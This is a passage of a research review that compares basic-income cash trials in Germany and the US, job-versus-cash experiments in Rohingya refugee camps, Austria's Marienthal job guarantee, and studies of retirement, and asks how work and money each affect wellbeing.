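*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), a report on a German cash trial, reviews studies of how lottery wins affect wellbeing, and their findings conflict. Two studies found that winning improved mental health. A Swedish study by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found no effect, and another found signs of harm, perhaps because managing a windfall is stressful. Most of the studies found that winners were more satisfied with their lives, but one based on a Dutch lottery did not.

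The Swedish study covered prizes of $100,000 or more. Each $100,000 raised long-run life satisfaction by 0.034 SD, or about 0.07 points on a 10-point scale with an SD of 2. Gedikli and colleagues put the loss of life satisfaction from unemployment at 0.25 SD, which would take about $735,000 to offset at the Swedish rate. Over 30 years, this is about $2,000 a month. The German panel implied 48,000 or 330,000 a month for a one-point loss, and those figures are still many times higher when scaled down to a loss of this size. People's satisfaction probably responds more to lasting wealth than to a change in one year's income, so the panel estimates are likely to be much too high.

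The lottery figure is rough because it assumes that the seventh $100,000 does as much good as the first. It is also based on people who mostly still had jobs. The Swedish prizes did not improve mental health, and if the same held for people without work, no sum would make up for the distress of unemployment.

### The German trial

About 140,000 private donors funded a trial in Germany that gave 122 people monthly payments, according to the *Basic Income Pilot Project* website of DIW Berlin, an economic research institute that helped run the trial. The published results cover 107 recipients. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income"), which campaigns for basic income, made the payments.

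More than two million people applied. Bohmann and colleagues restricted the trial to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had between €1,100 and €2,600 a month after tax, and excluded anyone on benefits for the long-term unemployed. They sorted the eligible people into groups of 32 who were as similar as possible in income, wellbeing, political views and other characteristics. They then drew 107 recipients by lot, two from each of 53 groups plus one more. The comparison group had 1,580 people.

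Recipients got €1,200 a month, tax free, for three years from spring 2021, which raised their household income by 46% to 110%. The only condition was that they fill in a survey every six months. To estimate the effect, the researchers compared how much the two recipients in each group had improved since the first survey with how much the other members had, then averaged the differences across groups.

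The table shows the results in SDs, averaged over the three years of payments.

| Measure | Change, recipients | Change, others | Effect of the money | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | +0.32 | +0.02 | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.45 |
| Sense of purpose | +0.12 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| Life satisfaction | +0.31 | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.57 |

These effects are large. The gain in mental health is bigger than the 0.19 SD that people lose on average when they become unemployed. The gain in purpose is the least certain, because recipients happened to start with a slightly weaker sense of purpose than non-recipients, and the gain is only weakly significant if the researchers don't adjust for starting scores.

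The gains in mental health held steady over the three years. Recipients' extra satisfaction with their income fell by about half, from 0.68 to 0.35 SD, as if they were getting used to the money. They became more satisfied with their work only in the second half of the trial.

Eighteen months after the last payment, most of the benefit remained. The researchers' combined index of mental health, purpose and life satisfaction was 0.38 SD higher among recipients during the trial, 0.33 SD higher six months after it ended and 0.36 SD higher a year after that. They attribute the continued benefit to lasting changes in people's lives. Recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends than the comparison group, travelled more, gave away 7% to 8% of the money and felt more in control of their lives. There is also some evidence that they slept longer.

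Another explanation is that many recipients still had some of the money. They saved about €455 a month more than the comparison group, or about €16,000 over three years. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that a temporary programme may be enough to produce lasting benefits, but the benefits could fade once the savings run out.

The money had little effect on whether people worked. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) checked the surveys against social security records for participants who consented, including 99 recipients. The share in employment fell by 4.5 percentage points among recipients and 4.2 among the others. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week relative to the comparison group, and about 3% moved to part-time jobs, but either difference could be due to chance. Recipients also sent fewer job applications. The researchers found no effect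 on how often people moved between jobs, though they had expected one.

The results are consistent with the money reducing employment by up to 5 percentage points, so the project's website, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, goes too far in summarizing them as "no one stops working".

All the wellbeing results rely on self-reports, and recipients may have wanted to make a basic income look good. The researchers reply that recipients supported the policy no more than the comparison group did at the end of the trial, and that the hours and jobs recipients reported matched official records. The researchers had also planned to measure stress hormones in hair samples, but too few people provided them. The comparison group may also have been unhappy about missing out. This might explain part of the effects on life satisfaction and purpose, since both fell in that group, but not the effect on mental health,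 since the group's mental health did not fall.

### The American trial

The largest American trial had a similar design to the German one and about nine times as many recipients. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and 2,000 others $50 a month. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Sam Altman, the company's co-founder, has often said that people may need some form of basic income as AI replaces them at work.

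Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Illinois or Texas. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, and the payments raised it by about 40%. Most joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, so they had not applied for a basic income. Vivalt and colleagues surveyed 96% of them near the end, after about two and a half years of payments.

Recipients were happier and more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group in the first year, but by the second year the difference had shrunk and was no longer significant. By the end, they scored slightly lower, though chance could explain that. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same pattern for stress and mental distress. Over the whole trial, the results rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 SD, a tenth of the German effect. Physical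 health did not improve either, though three years may be too short to see much change in people with an average age of 30.

Vivalt and colleagues found that the money reduced work. The share of recipients with jobs was 3.9 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, and recipients worked one to two hours a week less. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For each extra dollar they received, recipients earned 16 cents less and their households 29 cents less.

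Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They spent no more time on childcare or exercise, and those who worked did not have better jobs. They were more interested in starting a business but not significantly more likely to start one. Their spells without a job lasted 8.6 months on average, compared with 7.8 in the comparison group. Recipients spent nearly all the money as it came in, and by the end of the trial their net worth was about $1,000 lower than the comparison group's.

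Results from other trials are more mixed. A smaller trial in Stockton, California, paid 131 people $500 a month for two years, and *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* reports that they had less mental distress than a comparison group of 200. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports lower distress and better sleep among Black women in Georgia after two years of payments. But Bohmann and colleagues found no lasting improvement in mental health in a larger trial in Compton, California, which paid an average of $450 a month for two years.

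Evidence on employment is mixed too. An American Enterprise Institute review, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), covers 30 randomised American trials that published employment results. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. But only four trials paid 500 people or more, and smaller trials can't measure changes of a few points precisely.

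Finland's experiment instead compared a basic income with ordinary unemployment benefits, which people can lose when they find work. Verho and colleagues (2022) evaluated the experiment and, according to Bernhard and colleagues, found no effect on employment. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by two economists who worked on trials in Germany and Austria, describes the response as modest. Letting people keep the payment when they took a job therefore does not seem to have moved many into work. Neither account suggests that removing the conditions attached to unemployment benefits made people stop looking for work.

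### Why the German and American results differ

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People paid | 107 | 1,000 |
| Monthly payment | €1,200 | $1,000 |
| Increase in household income | 46% to 110% | About 40% |
| Average household at the start | 1 person | 3 people |
| Had jobs at the start | 94% | 58% |
| Effect on share with jobs | −0.3 points (not significant) | −3.9 points |
| Effect on weekly hours | −1.3 (not significant) | −1 to −2 |
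| Effect on mental health | +0.31 SD | 0.03 SD at most |
| Effect on savings | +€455 a month | None on balance |

The difference between the German and American effects on mental health is unlikely to be due to chance, since the lowest plausible German effect (0.16 SD) is five times the highest plausible American one.

Bohmann and colleagues emphasize household size most in their explanation. A German recipient could decide alone how to spend €1,200, while $1,000 in an average American household came to about $333 per person. They cite a study in Uganda in which cash did not improve the mental health of adolescent girls who had to spend it on their families' basic needs. But only a third of the Americans lived with a partner, so most had no partner to negotiate with over the money. More than half had children at home, so the cost of feeding and housing a family is a better explanation than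 a loss of control over the money.

By the end of the German trial, about a third of the participants were living with someone else, and the gains had not shrunk. This is weak evidence against the idea because most participants still lived alone. Comparing American recipients who lived alone with those who had families would be a better test.

The German team also suggests that its recipients could spend the money on better lives because the state already covered basic needs such as health care. When the American trial began, 29% of participants had no health insurance and 27% had skipped care because of the cost. But Miller and colleagues found that recipients spent only about $20 a month more on medical care, so doctors' bills did not use up the money. People who had skipped care were the only group whose mental health seemed to improve, though not significantly. If poor access to health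 care had cancelled the benefit, this group should have gained least. Other parts of Germany's welfare state, such as protection against dismissal, could still have played a role.

A third suggestion, from Bohmann and colleagues, is that the Americans lost some of the benefits of working, which may have offset the gain from the money. But even if everyone in the 3.9% who were out of work because of the payments had lost 0.5 SD of mental health, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 SD, which is too little to offset the gain. The evidence that the two groups differed in how much they worked is also weak, since the German study can't rule out a fall in employment as large as the American one.

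Savings may matter more. The Germans began with about €25,000 each and saved more than a third of the payments, while the Americans began with almost nothing and spent what they got. At the end, 72% of German recipients mentioned greater financial security when describing what the money had done for them. The Americans felt better about their finances only in the first year. This fits Fryer's theory that people suffer when they can't plan for the future, because an extra $1,000 this month does little for someone who will be back where they started when the payments stop. But neither trial randomly assigned people to save, so the idea is untested.

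The two trials also recruited differently. The Germans had applied for a well-publicised basic income trial, and may have been more likely to have plans for the money than the Americans, who had answered a letter about $50. This could explain part of the German effect even if every participant answered honestly. If so, a basic income for everyone would do less good than the German trial suggests.

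### What the payments left unchanged

The German and American payments lasted three years, so anyone who left a job would soon have needed another. American recipients searched harder for work in the final year, and their employment seemed to recover as the payments neared their end. A payment for life might lead more people to stop working, but it might also do more for recipients' wellbeing, because they could rely on it. Lottery prizes can last a lifetime, but the people who win enough to live on are a small and unusual group.

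Most recipients also kept their jobs. In Germany, 94% of participants were working when the trial began, so the gains there mainly show what money does for people who already have a job, not how they would feel with the money instead of the job. In the American trial, about 39 more people were out of work than would have been without the payments, too few for a reliable estimate of how leaving work affected them. Researchers can't just compare the recipients who left with those who stayed, because people leave for reasons that also affect their wellbeing, such as illness or a new baby. Trials that give some people cash and others a job, like one in refugee camps, come closer to separating the effects of money and work.

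Most people around the recipients still worked. Paying 107 people in a country of more than 80 million can't change whether Germans expect able adults to work, or how many of a recipient's friends are free on a weekday. It also doesn't affect wages, prices or the taxes that would fund a basic income for all. If the expectation to work causes much of the harm of joblessness, people who stopped working during these trials would have felt that harm in full, while people in a society with little paid work might not. The trials may therefore make life without work look worse than it would be under shared abundance. But they may also make it look better, because recipients who kept working still had the company and routine of a workplace.

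Alaska pays its whole population a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. According to Bernhard and colleagues, a study by Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend did not change the share of people with jobs but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The 2019 dividend was $1,606, so nearly all Alaskans of working age still needed another income.

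## Experiments that give people jobs

To compare the effects of work and money directly, researchers have to give some people a paid job and others the same amount of money without the work. One team of economists has done this twice in refugee camps in Bangladesh. In Austria, two other economists evaluated a programme that offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in the town that includes Marienthal.

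### A surveying job in the Rohingya camps

Between August and December 2017, about 780,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and settled in camps in southern Bangladesh. They are not allowed to take formal jobs, and restrictions on movement keep most from informal work outside the camps. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 camp residents aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks. About 30% were women, because the team could recruit only women whose husbands allowed it.

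The team assigned 149 neighbourhood blocks by lot to three groups for eight weeks, starting in late 2019.

- In 83 blocks, participants got a job that paid 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, or 450 taka ($5.30) a week.
- In 33 blocks, participants got 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute weekly survey.
- In 33 blocks, the comparison group got 50 taka a week for answering the same survey.

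An extra 450 taka a week at least doubled what a refugee could consume. Four times each working day, employees noted on illustrated sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as eating, praying or sitting idle. The work took about two and a half hours a day and required no reading. The team told employees that the information would help aid organisations serve the camp. Employees completed at least 98% of the work every week.

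The main outcome was an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability, each measured in SDs. The job raised the index by 0.21 over the comparison group, which means, roughly, that the average component improved by 0.21 SD. The cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance, but the difference between job and cash is too large for chance to explain easily. Depression fell by 0.24 SD among the employed, compared with 0.15 SD among mothers in the same camps who received a year of weekly counselling.

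Life satisfaction was the exception. It rose significantly with cash as well as with the job, and it had also risen with winnings in most of the lottery studies.

Employees may have exaggerated how well they felt to please the people who had hired them. But they also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, which are hard to fake. Six weeks after the job ended, they still reported less stress and more control over their lives than the comparison group.

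### Willingness to work for nothing

After the eight weeks, the team unexpectedly offered employees one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. A random draw then set the wage, so asking for more than they needed only risked losing them the work. Almost all employees (97%) wanted the extra week, and 73% of those, or about 70% of all employees, would do it for nothing. The paper's abstract gives 66% and its introduction 69%, but the detailed results imply about 70%.

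The team then offered the people willing to work for nothing 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings, to answer a short survey instead. Of this group, 78% still chose to work unpaid, which was 55% of all employees.

In the simplest version of the theory that work is a burden, nobody would do this. But the work was light and took only a few hours a week, and participants spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure or doing nothing, so they gave up little by working. They may also have hoped that it would lead to paid jobs, although the team had told them that no more work would follow. To test whether such hopes explained the gains in wellbeing, the team gave participants in half the blocks a certificate that they could show to future employers. The certificate made no difference to employees' wellbeing.

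### Which part of the job helped

The trial provides some evidence on each of Jahoda's five latent benefits, though the team could randomly vary only one, time structure. It gave some employees a calendar of their working days and told the others their schedule week by week. The two groups' wellbeing did not differ, which is weak evidence against the importance of time structure. Employees had only about half a conversation a day more than people who received cash, and the extra conversations took place on their days off. Employees also reported spending their time in much the same way as the cash group, and people who had been most idle at the start gained no more than others. This suggests that the job did not help mainly by keeping people busy.

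The strongest evidence is about status within the family. Participants ranked themselves against the relative who contributed most to the family, and the job raised this ranking by 0.17 SD more than cash did. Almost all of the difference came from men. The job raised men's ranking, while cash lowered it. Cash also seemed to make men's depression slightly worse. Women ranked themselves higher with either the job or cash. Rohingya men usually expect to provide for their families, so the norm theory explains this pattern at least as well as Jahoda's does.

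Hussam and colleagues also compared each employee's answers from week to week. Wellbeing was about 0.1 SD lower for each additional day since the person had last worked, so doing the work seems to have mattered, not only having a job.

### Paid work, cash and unpaid work compared

For its January 2023 trial, the team recruited 2,513 married couples in ten camps and chose by lot whether the husband or the wife would take part (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2024, *The Household at Work*). For six weeks, paid employees worked four days a week for 1,200 taka ($12). A cash group got the same amount without working, and an unpaid group, new in this trial, did the same work for only the 50-taka survey fee that everyone received. The pay was worth more than four times the food voucher each refugee lived on.

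Unpaid workers completed more than 90% of their tasks and cut their idle time by about as much as paid workers did. Like the paid workers, people in the cash group saved more and borrowed less. The paid job therefore combined the work and the money that the other groups received separately.

The table shows each group's gain on a similar index of wellbeing, compared with couples who received only the survey fee.

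| What the participant received | Men who took part | Their wives | Women who took part | Their husbands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Cash | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Unpaid work | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Paid work clearly helped men, and helped them more than cash did. Women's gain of 0.08 from work was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its difference from their 0.04 gain from cash could easily be due to chance. In *The favourable impact of livelihood opportunities for vulnerable Rohingya refugees*, a policy brief on the same trial, Lane and Kelley (2024) report that women benefited four times as much from work as from cash. But the figures in the full paper give a ratio of about two for women and four for men.

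Unpaid work produced no measurable benefit for men or women, although it filled as much time as the paid job. This is evidence against the idea that people without jobs mainly need something to do. It is weaker evidence about volunteering in general, because these people had not chosen a cause they cared about and knew that other refugees had won a wage for the same task in a draw.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that a separate payment and an unpaid activity cannot replace a paid job, but their evidence is weak. Averaged over men and women, paid work produced a gain of 0.09, while the gains from cash and unpaid work add up to 0.05, a difference that could be due to chance. No group received both cash and unpaid work, which would have been the closest equivalent to volunteering while living on a basic income.

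### Why the gains shrank

Averaged over men and women, the gain from paid work fell from 0.21 in the 2019–20 trial to 0.09 in the 2023 trial, and the gain from cash fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Measured separately, depression fell by 0.16 SD with paid work and 0.02 SD with cash. The gain from paid work was about three times the gain from cash in both trials, but the difference fell from 0.15 to 0.06.

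The researchers suggest that the gains shrank because depression had become less common in the camps and work easier to find. Neither claim is easy to confirm from their samples. In the 2024 paper they report that 38% of participants had at least moderate depression, the same share as in 2019–20. In their 2026 paper, which covers the couples in the paid-work and comparison groups, they report 22% for women and 18% for men. A smaller share of participants had worked in the month before the 2023 trial (7.6%) than before the earlier one (11%), but both trials excluded people who had worked much in the previous two weeks, so these figures are a poor guide to employment in the camps as a whole.

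Either of two design changes could also have made work look less valuable in 2023. The researchers did not present the job as a service to the community, and half the participants were women, who had gained less from work relative to cash in 2019–20 as well.

People were also less willing to work for nothing. Fewer than half of the paid employees who wanted an extra week of work in 2023 would do it unpaid (45% of men and 50% of women), and only about four in ten of those chose this over 200 taka. This implies fewer than one in five paid employees preferred unpaid work to the money, compared with 55% in 2019–20. About a third of the people who had already been working without pay were willing to continue. They may have valued something the questionnaires missed, or hoped for a paid job later.

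The two trials are fairly good evidence that a paid job can improve men's mental health more than the same amount of cash does, because the result appeared in two different samples. But the same researchers ran both trials with almost the same task, so neither independently confirms the other. The size of the advantage is uncertain, and the larger estimate from 2019–20 is not a safe basis for forecasts. The trials have not shown that a job does more than the cash for women.

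Both trials also compared the job with cash that lasted only six or eight weeks. This matters for Fryer's theory, because income that brief does little to help people plan for the future. In the German cash trial, three years of payments improved mental health by 0.31 SD, more than the job did in either camp trial. That comparison is very rough, because the refugees were poor and the German recipients had savings, but a job's advantage over cash might be smaller if the cash were permanent.

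### Wives, husbands and the expectation to provide

The table shows that wives gained when their husbands had paid work. They gained about as much when their husbands received cash or did unpaid work. They felt more valued in the family, and in all three cases they reported less abuse. Wives whose husbands had paid work were 31% less likely to report that their husbands had threatened them with physical harm in the previous month. Husbands gained nothing when their wives took part.

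Oddly, the cash and the unpaid work benefited wives but did almost nothing for the men themselves. Men with something to contribute may have treated their wives better, even if their own scores hardly moved. The wives' gains could also be due to chance. All three groups of wives were compared with the same group of fewer than 200 women, and if those women happened to be doing badly, all three effects would look too large.

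In *Household Preferences for Women's Employment* (2026), Hsu, Hussam and colleagues followed up with the couples in which one partner had held the paid job. When asked about a hypothetical six-month job, 71% of men and 59% of women said the husband should take it. Fifteen months after the original job ended, the team offered each couple one week of work and asked each partner privately who should have it. Of the men who had held the original job, 25% wanted their wife to take the new one, compared with 51% of the men whose wives had held the original job.

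Some couples may have wanted to keep the arrangement they knew. But the husbands of women who had worked were also less likely to think that women's employment in general causes tension at home. A few weeks' experience therefore seems to have changed opinions about who should work, which suggests that at least some norms around work can shift quickly. The experiment changed only which partner worked, though, not whether couples thought somebody should.

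Almost none of the women had ever held a paid job in Myanmar, and their community did not expect them to. Yet they gained nearly as much from the job as the men did. If a job helped people beyond its pay only because they were expected to work, the women should have gained little more than the value of the pay. The estimates for women are too imprecise to show whether they gained more than that.

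### A job guarantee in Marienthal

Marienthal, where Jahoda's team studied mass unemployment in the 1930s, is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service there guaranteed a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme so that they could evaluate it.

Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling, which they had to attend to keep their benefits. They could then refuse a job, but nobody who was offered one did. Some took ordinary jobs with a wage subsidy, but most worked for a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. Staff adapted the jobs to people's health, skills and available hours, and social workers continued to support them. Full-time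 pay was the minimum in the relevant collective agreement, about €1,500 a month in 2020, less than half the local average of €3,308.

On average, the first 62 participants had been unemployed for nearly half of the previous ten years. Kasy and Lehner paired them by sex, age, education, health, benefit level and past unemployment, among other things, then drew lots to decide which member of each pair would begin training in October 2020 and which in February 2021. By the first survey, that February, the early group had jobs and the late group was only beginning training.

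The early starters had more income and economic security, as expected. They also reported large gains in all five of Jahoda's latent benefits. The main effects ranged from about 0.1 to 0.65 on scales from 0 to 1. Physical health and traits such as patience and willingness to take risks changed little or not at all, as the economists had predicted. This makes it less likely that participants simply gave the most favourable answer to every question.

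The lottery could show only short-term effects, because everyone eventually got a job. It might also have missed benefits that began when people learned a job was coming. So Kasy and Lehner also surveyed 71 long-term unemployed people in similar towns. The later starters felt better and more respected than these people even before their jobs began, but most of the benefits came only with the job itself. The gains had largely lasted by the following year's survey. This suggests that the benefits of a job don't come only from its novelty in the first few weeks, the only period the camp trials could measure.

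But the Austrian evaluation had no group that received extra money without a job, so it can't separate the effect of work from that of a higher income. Participants also had unusually attentive employers. The first survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people without jobs had few places to meet anyone, which may have increased the effect on social contact.

### Displacement and cost

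If the guaranteed jobs had simply replaced ordinary ones, the programme would have helped its participants at the expense of other workers. To check, the economists estimated what unemployment in Gramatneusiedl would have been without the programme from a weighted average of other towns in the province:

estimated unemployment = 0.49 × Ebreichsdorf + 0.20 × Zeillern + 0.13 × Rußbach + small weights on four other towns

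The researchers chose the weights so that this average matched Gramatneusiedl's characteristics and its unemployment rate over the previous ten years, and they registered the weights before the programme started. Economists call this weighted average a synthetic control.

Long-term unemployment almost disappeared in Gramatneusiedl compared with this average, and short-term unemployment did not rise. If every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3% to 4.5% of the labour force, or by about 60 people. The method could have detected a rise that large, but it could have missed the loss of a few jobs. A small local programme also can't show what would happen to wages and private employers if a whole country guaranteed jobs.

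People in Gramatneusiedl left short-term unemployment faster than those in the comparison towns, despite the worry that they would stop looking for work as they approached nine months of unemployment, when they would qualify for the guarantee. Over three and a half years, eligible people were employed for 555 more days, partly because more of them found unsubsidised jobs or became self-employed.

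Kasy and Lehner's 2025 paper reports that the employment service's spending rose temporarily by 28% and that the rise in participants' income fully matched this. Their 2026 brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity puts the net public cost at about €220 per participant per month and the gain in participants' income at €153. On these later figures, the income gain was about 70% of the cost, and the remaining €67 a month paid for the other benefits of having a job. The net cost is low because the state would otherwise have paid unemployment benefits, and because the social enterprise earned money and its workers paid taxes. A guarantee for people who were not already claiming benefits would cost more per person.

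### Guaranteed jobs or basic income

In the same brief, the two economists argue that a job guarantee and a basic income complement each other. A basic income gives people security and freedom to choose, while a job guarantee provides the routine, company and recognition that cash does not reliably bring. They expect the long-term unemployed to benefit more from a job, and most other people to benefit more from cash.

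Their evidence comes from different people in different programmes. Recipients in the German cash trial were mostly employed and in their twenties and thirties, while the Austrian participants had often been out of work for years. Nobody knows how the Austrians would have responded to €1,200 a month with no job attached, or the Germans to a job guarantee. Only the camp trials gave cash and jobs to comparable people, and those trials lasted a few weeks.

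Kasy and Lehner also argue that a government should not make people work for their benefits, even if work is good for them. Standard economics assumes that people choose the best of their options. Offering a job adds an option, so it can't make anyone worse off, while requiring people to take the job removes the option of receiving benefits without working. Jahoda would have questioned whether people always choose what is best for them, because she thought that jobs helped people partly by obliging them to turn up. Everyone who was offered a job in Marienthal took it, which gives some support to voluntary jobs. But the job paid more than unemployment benefits, so this doesn't show that people would seek out structure if they already had enough money.

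Both policies could also change how employers treat workers who never use them. Someone who can fall back on a guaranteed job or income can more easily refuse low pay or leave an abusive boss. That would matter in a future of dependence, but only if the guarantee's providers could not easily withdraw it.

### The Civilian Conservation Corps and Job Corps

The best evidence on whether a temporary job still matters decades later comes from the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal programme that employed young American men, most of them from poor families, to plant trees and build parks between 1933 and 1942. Aizer and colleagues (2024) linked its enrolment records to later census, military, earnings and death records. They found that men who served longer earned more over their lifetimes and lived longer, although they were no more likely to have a job soon after leaving.

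The researchers concluded that evaluations lasting only a few years understate what such programmes achieve. But the corps also housed and fed the men and gave them medical care, and those who served longer grew taller, so better food may explain part of the gain in health. The researchers could not randomly assign how long each man served, so they adjusted for differences between those who stayed and those who left early, which is less reliable.

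Job Corps, a federal programme founded in 1964, offers training to disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, usually in residential centres. In a large randomised trial that began in the 1990s, Schochet and colleagues (2008) found that the programme raised earnings for several years, but the gains then faded for all except the oldest participants. The trial is only limited evidence of how work affects wellbeing, because Job Corps mainly provides training rather than jobs.

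### Who took part

Nearly all the people in these experiments wanted a job and had little chance of finding one. In the 2023 camp trial, couples could join only if both husband and wife were willing to work. The Austrian programme served people whom employers had passed over for months or years. The samples did not include people who are content without paid work, such as many retirees and homemakers, so applying the results to them would probably overstate what a job would add to their lives.

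Refugees who did not work also had few good ways to spend their time. They could not travel freely, study for a profession or spend much on a hobby. Someone with a secure income in a rich country would have more to do, so a part-time surveying job might add much less to their life.

Few people of working age in the camps have jobs, so the camps offer a rare chance to see whether the norm to work weakens when joblessness is common. More than five years after the Rohingya fled, men still gained more from a job than from the same amount of money without one, and most couples still thought the husband should be the one to take the job. Joblessness on this scale had not removed the expectation that men should earn. But the refugees had grown up where men worked, and in the camps the law kept them from working, rather than abundance making work unnecessary. Their children, who are growing up in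 the camps, might come to see that expectation differently.

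## Retirement, homemaking and guaranteed public jobs

Like the people in the job experiments, retirees and homemakers have no paid job, but few people think they ought to have one. If being out of work hurts people mainly because others disapprove or because they didn't choose it, retirees and homemakers should do much better than the unemployed. For decades, citizens of the Gulf states could expect a government job.

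### How people fare after they retire

Chan and colleagues cite reviews of several large American surveys in which more than 90% of retirees were satisfied with their lives, a share that has been stable for decades. Americans aged 60 or over, retired or not, rate their lives at 7 or 8 out of 10, compared with a national average of 7.7.

These averages could hide a minority who do badly. Mo Wang, a management researcher, looked for such a group in *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (2007), using two samples of 994 and 1,066 older Americans. Wang assumed that each sample contained a few groups whose wellbeing changed differently over time, then estimated each group's pattern and who belonged to it. According to Chan and colleagues, no group declined permanently: about 70% of retirees hardly changed, about 25% dipped and then recovered, and about 5% improved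 steadily, often after leaving stressful or unhappy jobs.

The samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so some of those who fared worst are probably missing. With only about a thousand people in each sample, Wang could also have missed a small group that never recovered. *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* (Abramowska-Kmon and Łątkowski, 2021) describes the 25% as people whose wellbeing declined, without mentioning that they recovered. It also cites a German study in which 15% of retirees became more satisfied with their lives, 9% became less satisfied and the rest hardly changed. In its own Polish data, retirement did not change happiness, but it made men lonelier unless they kept some paid work.

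How people feel after retiring depends partly on the job they leave. In the *Finnish Retirement and Aging Study*, distress fell sharply after retirement, especially among people with poor working conditions. Chan and colleagues report that retirees on average have a slightly weaker sense of purpose, but that people leaving physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain purpose. *Changes in Subjective Well-Being During Retirement Transition* (Zhou, 2022) found that life satisfaction in China began to rise two years before retirement and stayed higher for at least four years afterwards. Comparing life satisfaction after retirement with that in the last year of work would therefore miss part of the gain.

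### Chosen and forced retirement

Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire, for reasons such as ill health, a layoff or a relative who needed care. Chan and colleagues report that these people have worse mental and physical health than those who chose to retire, even after accounting for income, earlier health and type of job. Mental health declines steeply among people pushed out by employers or illness, but not among those who left to pursue their own interests or spend time with family.

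Choice also matters for people who keep working after retirement. A job seems to help those who want one, but Abramowska-Kmon and Łątkowski cite research in which pensioners who kept working because they needed the money were less satisfied than pensioners who had stopped.

Chan and colleagues treat choice as a main reason retirees do so much better than the unemployed. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because whatever forces people to retire may harm them directly. A layoff costs money, and an illness can make people miserable whether or not they are working. Researchers can adjust only for the health problems their surveys record. People who are unhappy in retirement may also remember the decision as less voluntary than it seemed at the time.

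### Using pension ages to isolate the effect of retirement

People often retire because their health is failing, which makes retirement look harmful. To avoid this problem, researchers use the age at which the state starts paying a pension. Many people retire when they reach that age, and their health does not suddenly change on that birthday. In its simplest form the calculation is

effect of retiring = (average score above pension age − average score below it) ÷ (share retired above − share retired below)

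In *Heterogeneous associations of retirement with health and behaviors* (2025), Sato and Noguchi used a more elaborate version of this method to study 106,927 people aged 50 to 70 in 35 countries. Of those who had reached the official pension age, 79.5% had retired, compared with 26.8% of younger people, a difference of 52.7 percentage points. Suppose, as an invented example, that people above the pension age score 0.05 SD higher on a health measure after allowing for normal ageing. The effect of retiring is then 0.05 ÷ 0.527, or about 0.09 SD. The method assumes that reaching the pension age affects health only by leading people to retire. The result applies to people who retire because they have reached that age, not to those forced out by illness years earlier.

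Sato and Noguchi used pension ages to estimate the effect of retirement on health. They found that retiring improved people's ratings of their own health by 0.14 SD and raised the share who could manage everyday tasks without help by 2.7 percentage points. Women gained more than men. They also exercised more and smoked less after retiring, while men's habits did not clearly change. People who dropped out of the surveys had been in slightly worse health than those who stayed, so these estimates may be a little too high. When Sato and Noguchi instead compared the same people before and after retirement, retirement seemed to worsen their health.

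### Whether retirement harms memory

Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability declines faster without a job. Chan and colleagues cite Rohwedder and Willis (2010), who compared countries with different pension rules and concluded that early retirement significantly reduces cognitive ability. This fits the idea that people lose abilities they stop using. But countries with early pensions may differ in other ways that affect memory, such as how much schooling older people had.

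Chan and colleagues call the link between retirement and cognitive decline "established", partly because later American and British studies also found it. One of these, *Effect of retirement on cognitive function* (Xue, Cadar and colleagues, 2018), followed people for years before and after they retired. Xue, Cadar and colleagues accept that failing memory may still have led some people to retire.

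Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion from the same surveys. Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025), in *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, cite a review that reran earlier analyses and found that the results depended heavily on the statistical method. They then used pension ages to study 7,432 people in 19 countries who were all working at the start. Those who had retired remembered 1.35 more words than those still working, on a test with a maximum score of 20.

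That estimate is probably too high. The plausible range is 0.3 to 2.4 words, and without any adjustment the retirees remembered slightly fewer words than the workers (10.8 against 11.1). In the larger study of 35 countries, Sato and Noguchi found a gain of only 0.28 words for women and no clear effect for men. When they limited that sample to people aged 52 to 68, men's scores fell after retirement. Overall, the evidence does not show that retirement harms memory for most people, though it may for some men.

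### Retiring from unemployment

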